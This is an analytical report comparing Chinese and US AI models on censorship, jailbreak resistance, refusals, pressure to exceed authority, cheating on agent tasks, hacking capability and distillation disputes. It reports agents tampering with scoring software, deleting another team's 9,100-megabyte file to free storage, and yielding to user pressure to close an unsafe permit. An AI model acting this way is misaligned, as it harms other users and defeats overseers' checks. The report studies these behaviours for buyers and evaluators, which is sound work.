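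Developers can remove many of the restrictions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups changed R1's answers on political subjects while largely preserving its benchmark scores. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Qwen3 model while it ran, and the model gave a balanced answer to a previously refused question about young Chinese people's political views. Kimi K2.7 complied in a surveillance scenario before Cognition retrained it and refused afterwards, so training can change political behaviour in either direction.

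Training for an unrelated skill, such as Harvey's legal training of Kimi K3, probably leaves most of a model's political restrictions in place, though none of these experiments tested this directly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's weights can pass on its restrictions without users knowing.

The American skew in moral values is probably at least as durable, since it remains after Chinese developers' own post-training. The shift in product recommendations would probably remain too, because Claude also has it. A product maker could reduce it more simply by stating the user's country in the agent's standing instructions. To test for insecure code, the maker would have to give the finished product the same tasks many times, changing only the customer's name or location.

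## Comparisons between laboratories of the same country

The average difference between Chinese and American models is useful to a buyer only if models from the same country behave alike. Otherwise, the buyer needs to know which laboratory trained the model, and perhaps which version the product uses. In four sets of tests from 2026, a model's country of origin predicted which plainly worded requests it would refuse, but was a poor predictor of most other behaviour.

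### How much of the variation goes with country

Suppose testers give each model *i* a score xᵢ. Let m be the average of all the scores, m_c the average for country *c*, and n_c the number of models from that country. The share of the variation that goes with country is

share = Σ n_c(m_c − m)² / Σ(xᵢ − m)².

The share is 1 if the countries' averages differ and every model scores exactly its country's average. It is 0 if both countries have the same average, however much their models differ.

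A random split of the models into two groups would usually produce some difference between the group averages. For N models, a random split is expected to account for 1/(N − 1) of the variance between models, or 14 per cent for eight models. A share below that level is no evidence that country matters.

The same formula would overstate how similar models from the same laboratory are, because most laboratories have only one model in each test, and a single model always matches its own average. A fairer check compares the similarity of two models from the same laboratory with that of two models from different laboratories.

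### A game between strategies

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compared laboratories using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but these matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so players could punish a defector later.

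The models wrote strategies for the game instead of choosing each move. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 each described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in English. GPT-5.4 Mini then turned all of them into code, so that differences in the four models' coding skill would not affect the comparison.

Each simulation started with twelve agents, four of each attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent, until all twelve had the same attitude. The measure of aggressive outcomes is the share of 500 simulations that ended with only aggressive agents. That share would be about a third if attitude made no difference.

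The share was 9 per cent for DeepSeek, 8 for GLM, 2 for Kimi and 1 for Qwen. In earlier results for Western models, all American, it was 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent each for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The Chinese and American models both average 5.0 per cent, so country explains none of the variation. Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively groups DeepSeek with GLM and Qwen with Kimi, and concludes that the laboratory determines how cooperative a model is.

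The evidence that a model's country is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence that its laboratory is a good one. The highest and lowest results among the Western models both come from Google models. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Western average would be 2 per cent, so the exact match between the Chinese and Western averages is partly luck.

How the Chinese models group also depends on how the game is set up. When the prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, DeepSeek had the lowest rate of aggressive outcomes of the four (13 per cent), and Kimi had 18 per cent. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, Qwen's rate rose from 1 per cent to 44 per cent, the highest of the four.

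Four of the six differences between pairs of Chinese laboratories were statistically significant. But all 500 simulations for a model drew on the same 75 strategies that the model had written, so the test establishes differences only between these sets of strategies. The laboratories might not differ in the same way if their models wrote new ones.

A model can also have a low share of aggressive outcomes without being peaceful. Qwen's aggressive strategies died out because they were crude. They never cooperated, and they earned about 1 point per round, while its cooperative strategies earned 2.3.

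The comparison with Western models is the weakest part of the study, because each Western provider's own model converted its strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar tested the effect of this step by having DeepSeek V4 reconvert about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, and the share of aggressive outcomes changed by no more than 4 points. All the prompts were in English, so Chinese prompts might give different results.

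### Agents under pressure to exceed their authority

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools that are closer to the work of an agent product. In one, an agent reviews a building permit whose summary lists all inspections as passed, although the original records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. A user presses the agent to close the case before a deadline. GPT-5.4 played the user for up to four turns and then judged whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe.

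The researchers tested six Chinese and six American models. The table shows the models' results on a subset of 224 episodes per model, for which the researchers also measured how often the agent completed at least part of its task.

| Model | Country | Weights | Unsafe episodes | Task at least partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | closed | 0.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | closed | 3.6% | 52.2% |
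| GLM-5.1 | China | open | 16.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | US | closed | 45.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | China | closed | 55.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | open | 58.9% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | open | 63.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | closed | 65.6% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | China | open | 68.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | closed | 83.5% | 22.8% |
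| Doubao Seed 1.6 | China | closed | 88.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | open | 92.9% | 16.5% |

GLM-5.1 ranked behind only the Claude models, and it completed more of its tasks than any other model. Refusals do not explain its ranking, since it refused or stopped unnecessarily in 9 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 and 26 per cent for the two Claude models. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

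An average of 59 per cent of episodes were unsafe for the Chinese models and 49 per cent for the American models, but only 3 per cent of the variation is associated with country. If each American model is compared with each Chinese one, the American model is safer in 20 of the 36 pairs, only slightly more than half.

On average, models from different countries were 35 points apart, models from different laboratories in the same country were 40 points apart, and models from the same laboratory were 15 points apart. This suggests that the laboratory is a better guide than the country, but there are only three same-laboratory pairs. The two Claude models were close together, as were the two DeepSeek models, but the two Gemini models were 38 points apart.

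Whether a model's weights were public didn't predict the results either. Llama, which is open-weight, did worst, but the next two worst were closed models, and GLM-5.1 is open-weight.

The country averages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and without them the American average falls to 33 per cent. The share of variation associated with country then rises to 17 per cent, compared with the 11 per cent expected if ten models were split at random. Even then, most of the variation is between models from the same country.

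In a check of 160 episodes, individual human reviewers agreed with the judge, GPT-5.4, 78 per cent of the time and with each other 80 per cent of the time. This much disagreement could reverse the order of Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but is unlikely to reverse that of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent can also cheat without any pressure from a user. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring software and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

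| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models in the table are American. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 tested, along with models from the American company Nvidia. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, so the Z.ai and Moonshot models must have cheated in less than 50.9 per cent of runs.

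Ruling out Chinese models would have helped a buyer avoid some poor results, but the two worst models are not Chinese. Choosing a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have worked much better, since their models have the seven lowest rates. Knowing that a model comes from Google is of little help, because the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

The ranking of the laboratories can also change from one test to another. In July 2026 AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests and found that OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs and Anthropic models in 7.8 to 9.1 per cent, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*. OpenAI's newest models then did better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's results. The tasks and models were different, so OpenAI may have improved its training, or its models may cheat more on hacking tasks. AISI thinks cheating depends largely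 on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

A laboratory that does well on one kind of behaviour may do badly on another. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the safest Chinese model when a user pressed it to exceed its authority, but Z.ai was among the worst developers for cheating. A good result for one GLM model under user pressure is therefore weak evidence that another GLM model will not cheat.

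### Refusals, where country matters more

The best case for grouping models by country comes from *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models for schools. *ELBench* gave nine models 250 requests that, by its standard, a model in a classroom should decline. A separate test used 100 jailbreaks, many of which asked the model to play a role. The table shows the seven general-purpose models.

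| Model | Country | Declined the requests | Resisted the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 50.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 39.5% | 100% |

Among the seven general-purpose models in the study, every Chinese model declined more of the requests than every American one, and 76 per cent of the variation in refusal rates is associated with country. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 35 possible sets of three models contains the three lowest rates, and that set is the three American models. The study also included two Chinese models for education, which declined 75.4 and 99.7 per cent of the requests.

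Part of the gap comes from which requests the benchmark's scoring requires models to decline. Some requests involve harms that most countries would recognise, such as illegal activity, dangerous instructions and breaches of privacy. Others involve what Jiang and colleagues call region-specific content, including state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion. The gap between Chinese and American models was 28.9 points wider on the region-specific requests (95 per cent confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5 points).

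A high refusal rate on those requests shows that a model follows Chinese norms for schools, but a school elsewhere might want the model to answer some of them. The Chinese models also declined more of the generally harmful requests, so political restrictions do not explain the whole gap.

The same models ranked differently on jailbreaks. GPT-5.4, which had declined the fewest plain requests, resisted every jailbreak, and so did Doubao. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined nearly all the plain requests but resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks. Country accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in jailbreak resistance, less than the 17 per cent expected from a random split of seven models. The laboratory did not precisely predict resistance either, since the two DeepSeek models were 25 points apart.

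On a test of teaching tasks, such as planning lessons and guiding a pupil through a problem, the three American models also outscored the four general-purpose Chinese models, with scores of 92.7 to 94.6 against 79.2 to 89.7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse reduces the openness that good teaching requires. With only 45 tasks and so few models, another difference between the groups could explain the result just as well.

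### When country is a useful guide

The table compares the four results for which a share can be calculated. The ELBench rows include only the general-purpose models.

| Behaviour | Study | Chinese average (range) | US average (range) | Share that goes with country | Expected from a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining plain requests | Jiang and colleagues | 88% (61–99) | 44% (40–50) | 76% | 17% |
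| Resisting jailbreaks | Jiang and colleagues | 70% (43–100) | 81% (54–100) | 7% | 17% |
| Unsafe agent episodes | Jia and colleagues | 59% (16–88) | 49% (1–93) | 3% | 9% |
| Aggressive outcomes in the game | Zúñiga Bolívar | 5% (1–9) | 5% (2–14) | 0% | 14% |

A model's country of origin is most useful for predicting how it handles political and other region-specific requests, which is consistent with the censorship tests described earlier. All Chinese developers must follow the same content rules at home, so a buyer can reasonably expect an untested Chinese model to restrict its answers to such requests, although Doubao's 61 per cent shows that the strength of these restrictions varies.

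No comparable rule makes all the developers in one country train their agents alike to respect limits on their authority or to avoid cheating. For these behaviours, a model's country is a misleading guide. A buyer who favoured American models over Chinese ones would reject GLM-5.1 for work where it was safer than four of the six American models tested, and might accept Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated more often than any Chinese model Gray Swan tested. Knowing the laboratory helps more with Anthropic's models than with Google's, whose versions differ so much that only a result for the exact model helps much.

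## Official documents on why the models differ

Laws, company reports and government statements point to four possible causes of the differences between Chinese open-weight models and closed US models: Chinese content rules, developers' safety work, limits on computing power, and training on the outputs of US models. Each could explain only some of the differences. For example, limits on computing power would not make a model avoid discussing Tiananmen Square, and content rules have little to do with price.

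### Content and registration rules

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or divide the country. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it and correct the cause, for instance by training the model further. Developers therefore have a legal reason to train restrictions into a model's weights as well as use filters.

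In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a security standard for model providers. A national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text requires a provider to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

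These rules fit the political refusals in the experiments well. They may also explain why some Chinese models are stricter than others, since each provider writes its own questions and two models can pass with quite different restrictions.

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. An American company that runs Kimi's weights for American customers therefore has no duties under the measures, and a developer does not have to censor a version meant only for use abroad. The restrictions probably reach foreign users because training one model is cheaper than training two. This is an inference, supported by DeepSeek R1's refusals without any outside filter. Other restrictions apply only on the developer's own service. Kimi K2.6, for example,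 refused questions there but answered the same ones through an intermediary.

China may soon extend its AI rules beyond public services. It has no single national AI law yet, but on 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency announced faster work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and that safety standards would apply from development onwards. Such standards could affect a model's weights before release, and therefore the model's behaviour wherever people use it. The officials gave no timetable, and a future law cannot explain how current models behave.

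An October 2026 draft of China's export control list would add 23 AI items, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The effect on open-weight developers would depend on whether the authorities treat publishing weights as an export.

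### Published safety work

US developers publish two kinds of safety document. A system card, or model card, describes the tests run on one model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers hijacking attacks, deception and help with biological weapons. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will require if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

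US developers do not always publish safety documentation when they release a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

Chinese developers have mostly published their safety results in technical reports. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 compared the model with other open-weight models on harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. DeepSeek added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The paper rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and advised those hosting the model to add controls. MiniMax's January 2025 report on its MiniMax-01 models says the company rewarded harmlessness, among other qualities, in training.

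Z.ai published less about GLM-5.2. CAISI compared its findings with Z.ai's in each field and noted that Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. The company, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included a promise to publish a safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. It cautioned that the index rewards voluntary self-regulation and disclosure, which matter less in China because the state already regulates AI. A Chinese developer may have given the authorities a security assessment that foreign customers never see. But the Chinese standard focuses on content, so the assessment may contain little about hijacked email agents.

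The documents show that the companies differ in what they disclose, which is weak evidence of how well their models will behave. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had published no results on agent security. Google had a safety framework and a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet that model was the most easily hijacked in the 2025 competition. Even so, the leading US companies probably do more safety work, if only because they have more money. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

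### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro describes a safety measure in more detail than developers usually give. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the post's section on hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although the company had not set out to teach this. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight version, Moonshot removed both the material and the tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

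Moonshot then measured the effect of the removals by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code on the target. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removals. Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent.

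The removals doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, cutting the model's odds of success from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. The released model's odds were still more than eight times K3's, which were 0.5 to 1. Exploiting a flaw takes general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and recovering from errors, and Moonshot deliberately continued to train those. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it probably kept any security knowledge K3 had.

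Artificial Analysis also measured a large overall gain, with K3 scoring 41 on its Cyber Index and K3.1 Pro scoring 64, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower than K3.1 Pro on that index, at 57, but beat it on Moonshot's test with 85.7 per cent. Which of these two open-weight models is better at hacking therefore depends on the test.

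Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It wrote that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI later found that K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, which is consistent with Moonshot's claim. But Moonshot's limit is relative to closed models, so as they improve, it permits increasingly dangerous open releases, regardless of how well defenders have prepared. Moonshot replies that defenders need open models too, for example to check old software that nobody reviews.

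China published its draft export controls on hacking technology a week before the launch, so Moonshot may have acted partly to satisfy regulators. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because changing two stages of training takes longer than a week, although the company could have known about the controls in advance. The removals show that at least one Chinese developer has changed a model's training to limit misuse and published the resulting loss of capability, but not that the others do the same.

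### Limits on computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, and the US government banned exports of that too a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The V3 technical report describes how DeepSeek designed the model around the slow connections, for instance by limiting how many machines processed each token.

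V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights it uses per token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would have needed 18 times as many. Chip limits therefore restrict the active weights and the training data much more than a model's total size. Kimi K3, another mixture-of-experts model, can have 2.8 trillion weights without having needed anything like the computation that number suggests.

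In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its having been trained with less computation than the leading closed models. DeepSeek also acknowledges that V3.2 needs more tokens to match the quality of their answers. These limitations are consistent with Chinese models' weaker results on hard knowledge tests and with Kimi's high token use, but V3.2 is an older model, and DeepSeek's explanation may not apply to Kimi, which Moonshot develops.

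The effect on price is less clear. A shortage of chips normally makes a service more expensive, and DeepSeek's double rates during Beijing office hours and Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions are signs of this. But the shortage also gave developers a reason to economise. DeepSeek's V2 report from 2024 describes a method that makes the stored history of a conversation 93 per cent smaller than in its earlier 67-billion-weight model. This makes cached input, where DeepSeek's price advantage is largest, cheaper to provide. The reports establish the technical savings, but not how much of the low price comes from them and how much from thin profit margins or state support.

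Chip limits might also encourage developers to release weights. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let foreign hosts run its model, and Moonshot's K3 licence allows it to charge the largest hosts. But Amazon, Nvidia and Meta release open weights without facing such a shortage, and Alibaba, which is under the same export controls as its rivals, kept Qwen4-Max closed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money. Asked about open source, he talked about attracting talent and building a technical culture.

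The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave another explanation in a November report: Beijing backs open-weight releases with policy and capital to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. The committee used this finding to argue for new US measures, and part of its report is classified. Chinese policy does openly encourage open-source AI, but Alibaba's changes of course suggest that companies decide for themselves which models to open.

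The controls may also limit some developers less than intended. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Moonshot's results are weaker evidence of what a developer can achieve without those chips.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one, and Anthropic considers the technique itself legitimate. The dispute is over Chinese companies that allegedly collected outputs from US services in violation of their terms of use.

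| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| April | White House | mostly China-based groups |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba |
| July | White House | Moonshot |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the most specific numbers. It alleges that three developers held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It also describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one and mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Mixing the traffic helps resellers avoid detection and makes it harder to prove which company was behind a given request.

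In April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations in a memo to federal agencies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Kratsios then accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

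The broadest accusation comes from a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development work. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. According to DeepSeek's own report, the figure covers only the final training run.

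For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the US models and the skills allegedly taken, but provide no request logs, sample exchanges or account records. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. This cannot be right as written, because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, though the agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may use under a permissive licence.

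Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the July accusation by pointing out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). No company could train a model of K3's size from scratch in two weeks. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 in June, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in post-training, when a fairly small number of good examples can noticeably change a model. The dates therefore limit how much Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs to train K3, but they don't rule it out. Shen also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and noted that copyright does not protect a model's outputs.

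In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's Commerce Ministry said that the July accusation lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejected the charge while arguing that the practice is common in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry repeated both points after the September advisory and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the two governments were about to hold talks, so both had reasons to take a hard line.

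DeepSeek wrote in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such answers deliberately. A model could plausibly pick up another model's habits by accident this way, so its calling itself ChatGPT or Claude is poor evidence of deliberate distillation.

Judging by the public record, Chinese companies probably obtained US models' outputs on a large scale in violation of the suppliers' terms, but the record does not show how much they gained. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1 per cent of the total. Distilled data could still matter a great deal in post-training, but the token counts alone do not support the agencies' claim that it is the core of these companies' work.

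### Why distillation makes models more alike

In its simplest form, distillation trains a student model to give a high probability to each answer the teacher wrote. If the teacher answers prompt x with text y, the student's average loss is

E[−log p_student(y | x)] = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student).

H is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they are the same. Training therefore pushes the student to copy everything in the teacher's answers, including how it solves problems and calls tools, its tone and its opinions, but only for the kinds of prompt in the data.

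Distillation from US models would thus help explain why Chinese models come close to the frontier within months. Along with shared English web text, it may also help explain why they answer moral surveys as Americans do. It cannot explain Chinese models' political refusals, which US models mostly lack.

Training on a US model's answers could help explain the Chinese models' weaker safeguards. A closed service's filters run outside the model, so a model trained on its answers does not copy them. A developer that collected answers to train on would also have reason to discard refusals as useless. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. They must have learned to do this from a US model's refusals or from their developers' own training.

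### Does filtering by US services leave gaps?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 was good at general coding but weak at exploiting software flaws. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of such work, and a model trained on it would fall behind in that area. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these filters off, so they measured skills that ordinary customers could not copy.

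Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, Chinese models should lag most in the subjects that US services filter. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, another model the agencies accuse of relying on distillation, allow a rough check. CAISI did not measure the middle column, which is a judgement about each type of task.

| Test | Likely to trigger US filters | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
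| ExploitBench | yes | 40.7 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | probably | 70.5 | 39.3 | 31.2 |
| PortBench | no | 78.0 | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | no | 81.0 | 75.3 | 5.7 |

Narrow skills and familiar test questions explain GLM-5.2's pattern of results better than gaps in distilled data do. The largest difference is on PortBench, which consists of ordinary programming tasks that should not trigger a safety filter. The small difference on SWE-Bench Verified is consistent with gaps in distilled data, but that test is public and developers may have trained on it.

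Kimi's later progress further weakens the suggestion. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released three months after K3, was far better at hacking, which Moonshot attributed to its own security data and training tasks. Cognition's SWE-2.1, which also started from K3, improved greatly on ExploitBench after more reinforcement learning. Distillation may have caused the original gap, but K3's weakness could just as well have come from too little training on such tasks.

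A better check would compare filtered and unfiltered subjects of equal difficulty across several Chinese models. Biology would be a good subject to use because US services also filter some of it. CAISI's biology questions cannot be used for this because CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy.

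## Assessing the safety of one product across borders

Most published safety tests examine a model, but customers buy a product with a model inside it. The argument for caution about applying such tests to products runs as follows:

1. A safety test measures one configuration: one set of weights with its post-training, in one scaffold, on one host, with certain safeguards, in one language.
2. A product usually differs from the tested configuration in several of these parts.
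3. Changing a part can change the behaviour that the test measured.
4. A test result therefore applies to a product only if none of the differences matter to that behaviour.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Two products that run on Claude Opus 5.5 share Anthropic's weights and post-training and differ mainly in scaffold and language, while two products based on Kimi K3 may also differ in weights, hosts and filters.

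### How much the setup matters

CAISI describes its configuration for GLM-5.2 in detail. It ran a compressed version of the weights, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It used a standard scaffold and capped the tokens for each agent task. It ran everything on its own servers, so it warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service or another host's. Capability scores also depend on the setup. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its instructions, scaffold and token budget differ.

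Products often differ from the tested model in several ways. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters also uses Qwen, which it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own infrastructure. A test of the original Qwen weights would not be a test of the product at either company.

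The weakest premise is that changing a part of a product changes its behaviour. Companies adjust their agents' instructions all the time, so if every change mattered, no test result would apply for long. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the setup of two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely improved success. Making the output more random lowered success for one of the two models. The models were weak on the harder puzzles, so a better model might have made more use of the extra tokens.

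Refusals are less stable than skill. Kimi K2.6 's refusals changed with the host, and Kimi K2.7's changed after Cognition retrained it. If a product's maker has changed only the scaffold or the host, the model's published skill scores are therefore still a reasonable guide to the product, but its published refusal rate may not be.

### The joint test of agents

The hacking experiment was half of an exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Its January 2026 report lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China took part, though the testers used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks. The testers withheld the models' names because they wanted to learn how to test agents rather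 than rank models.

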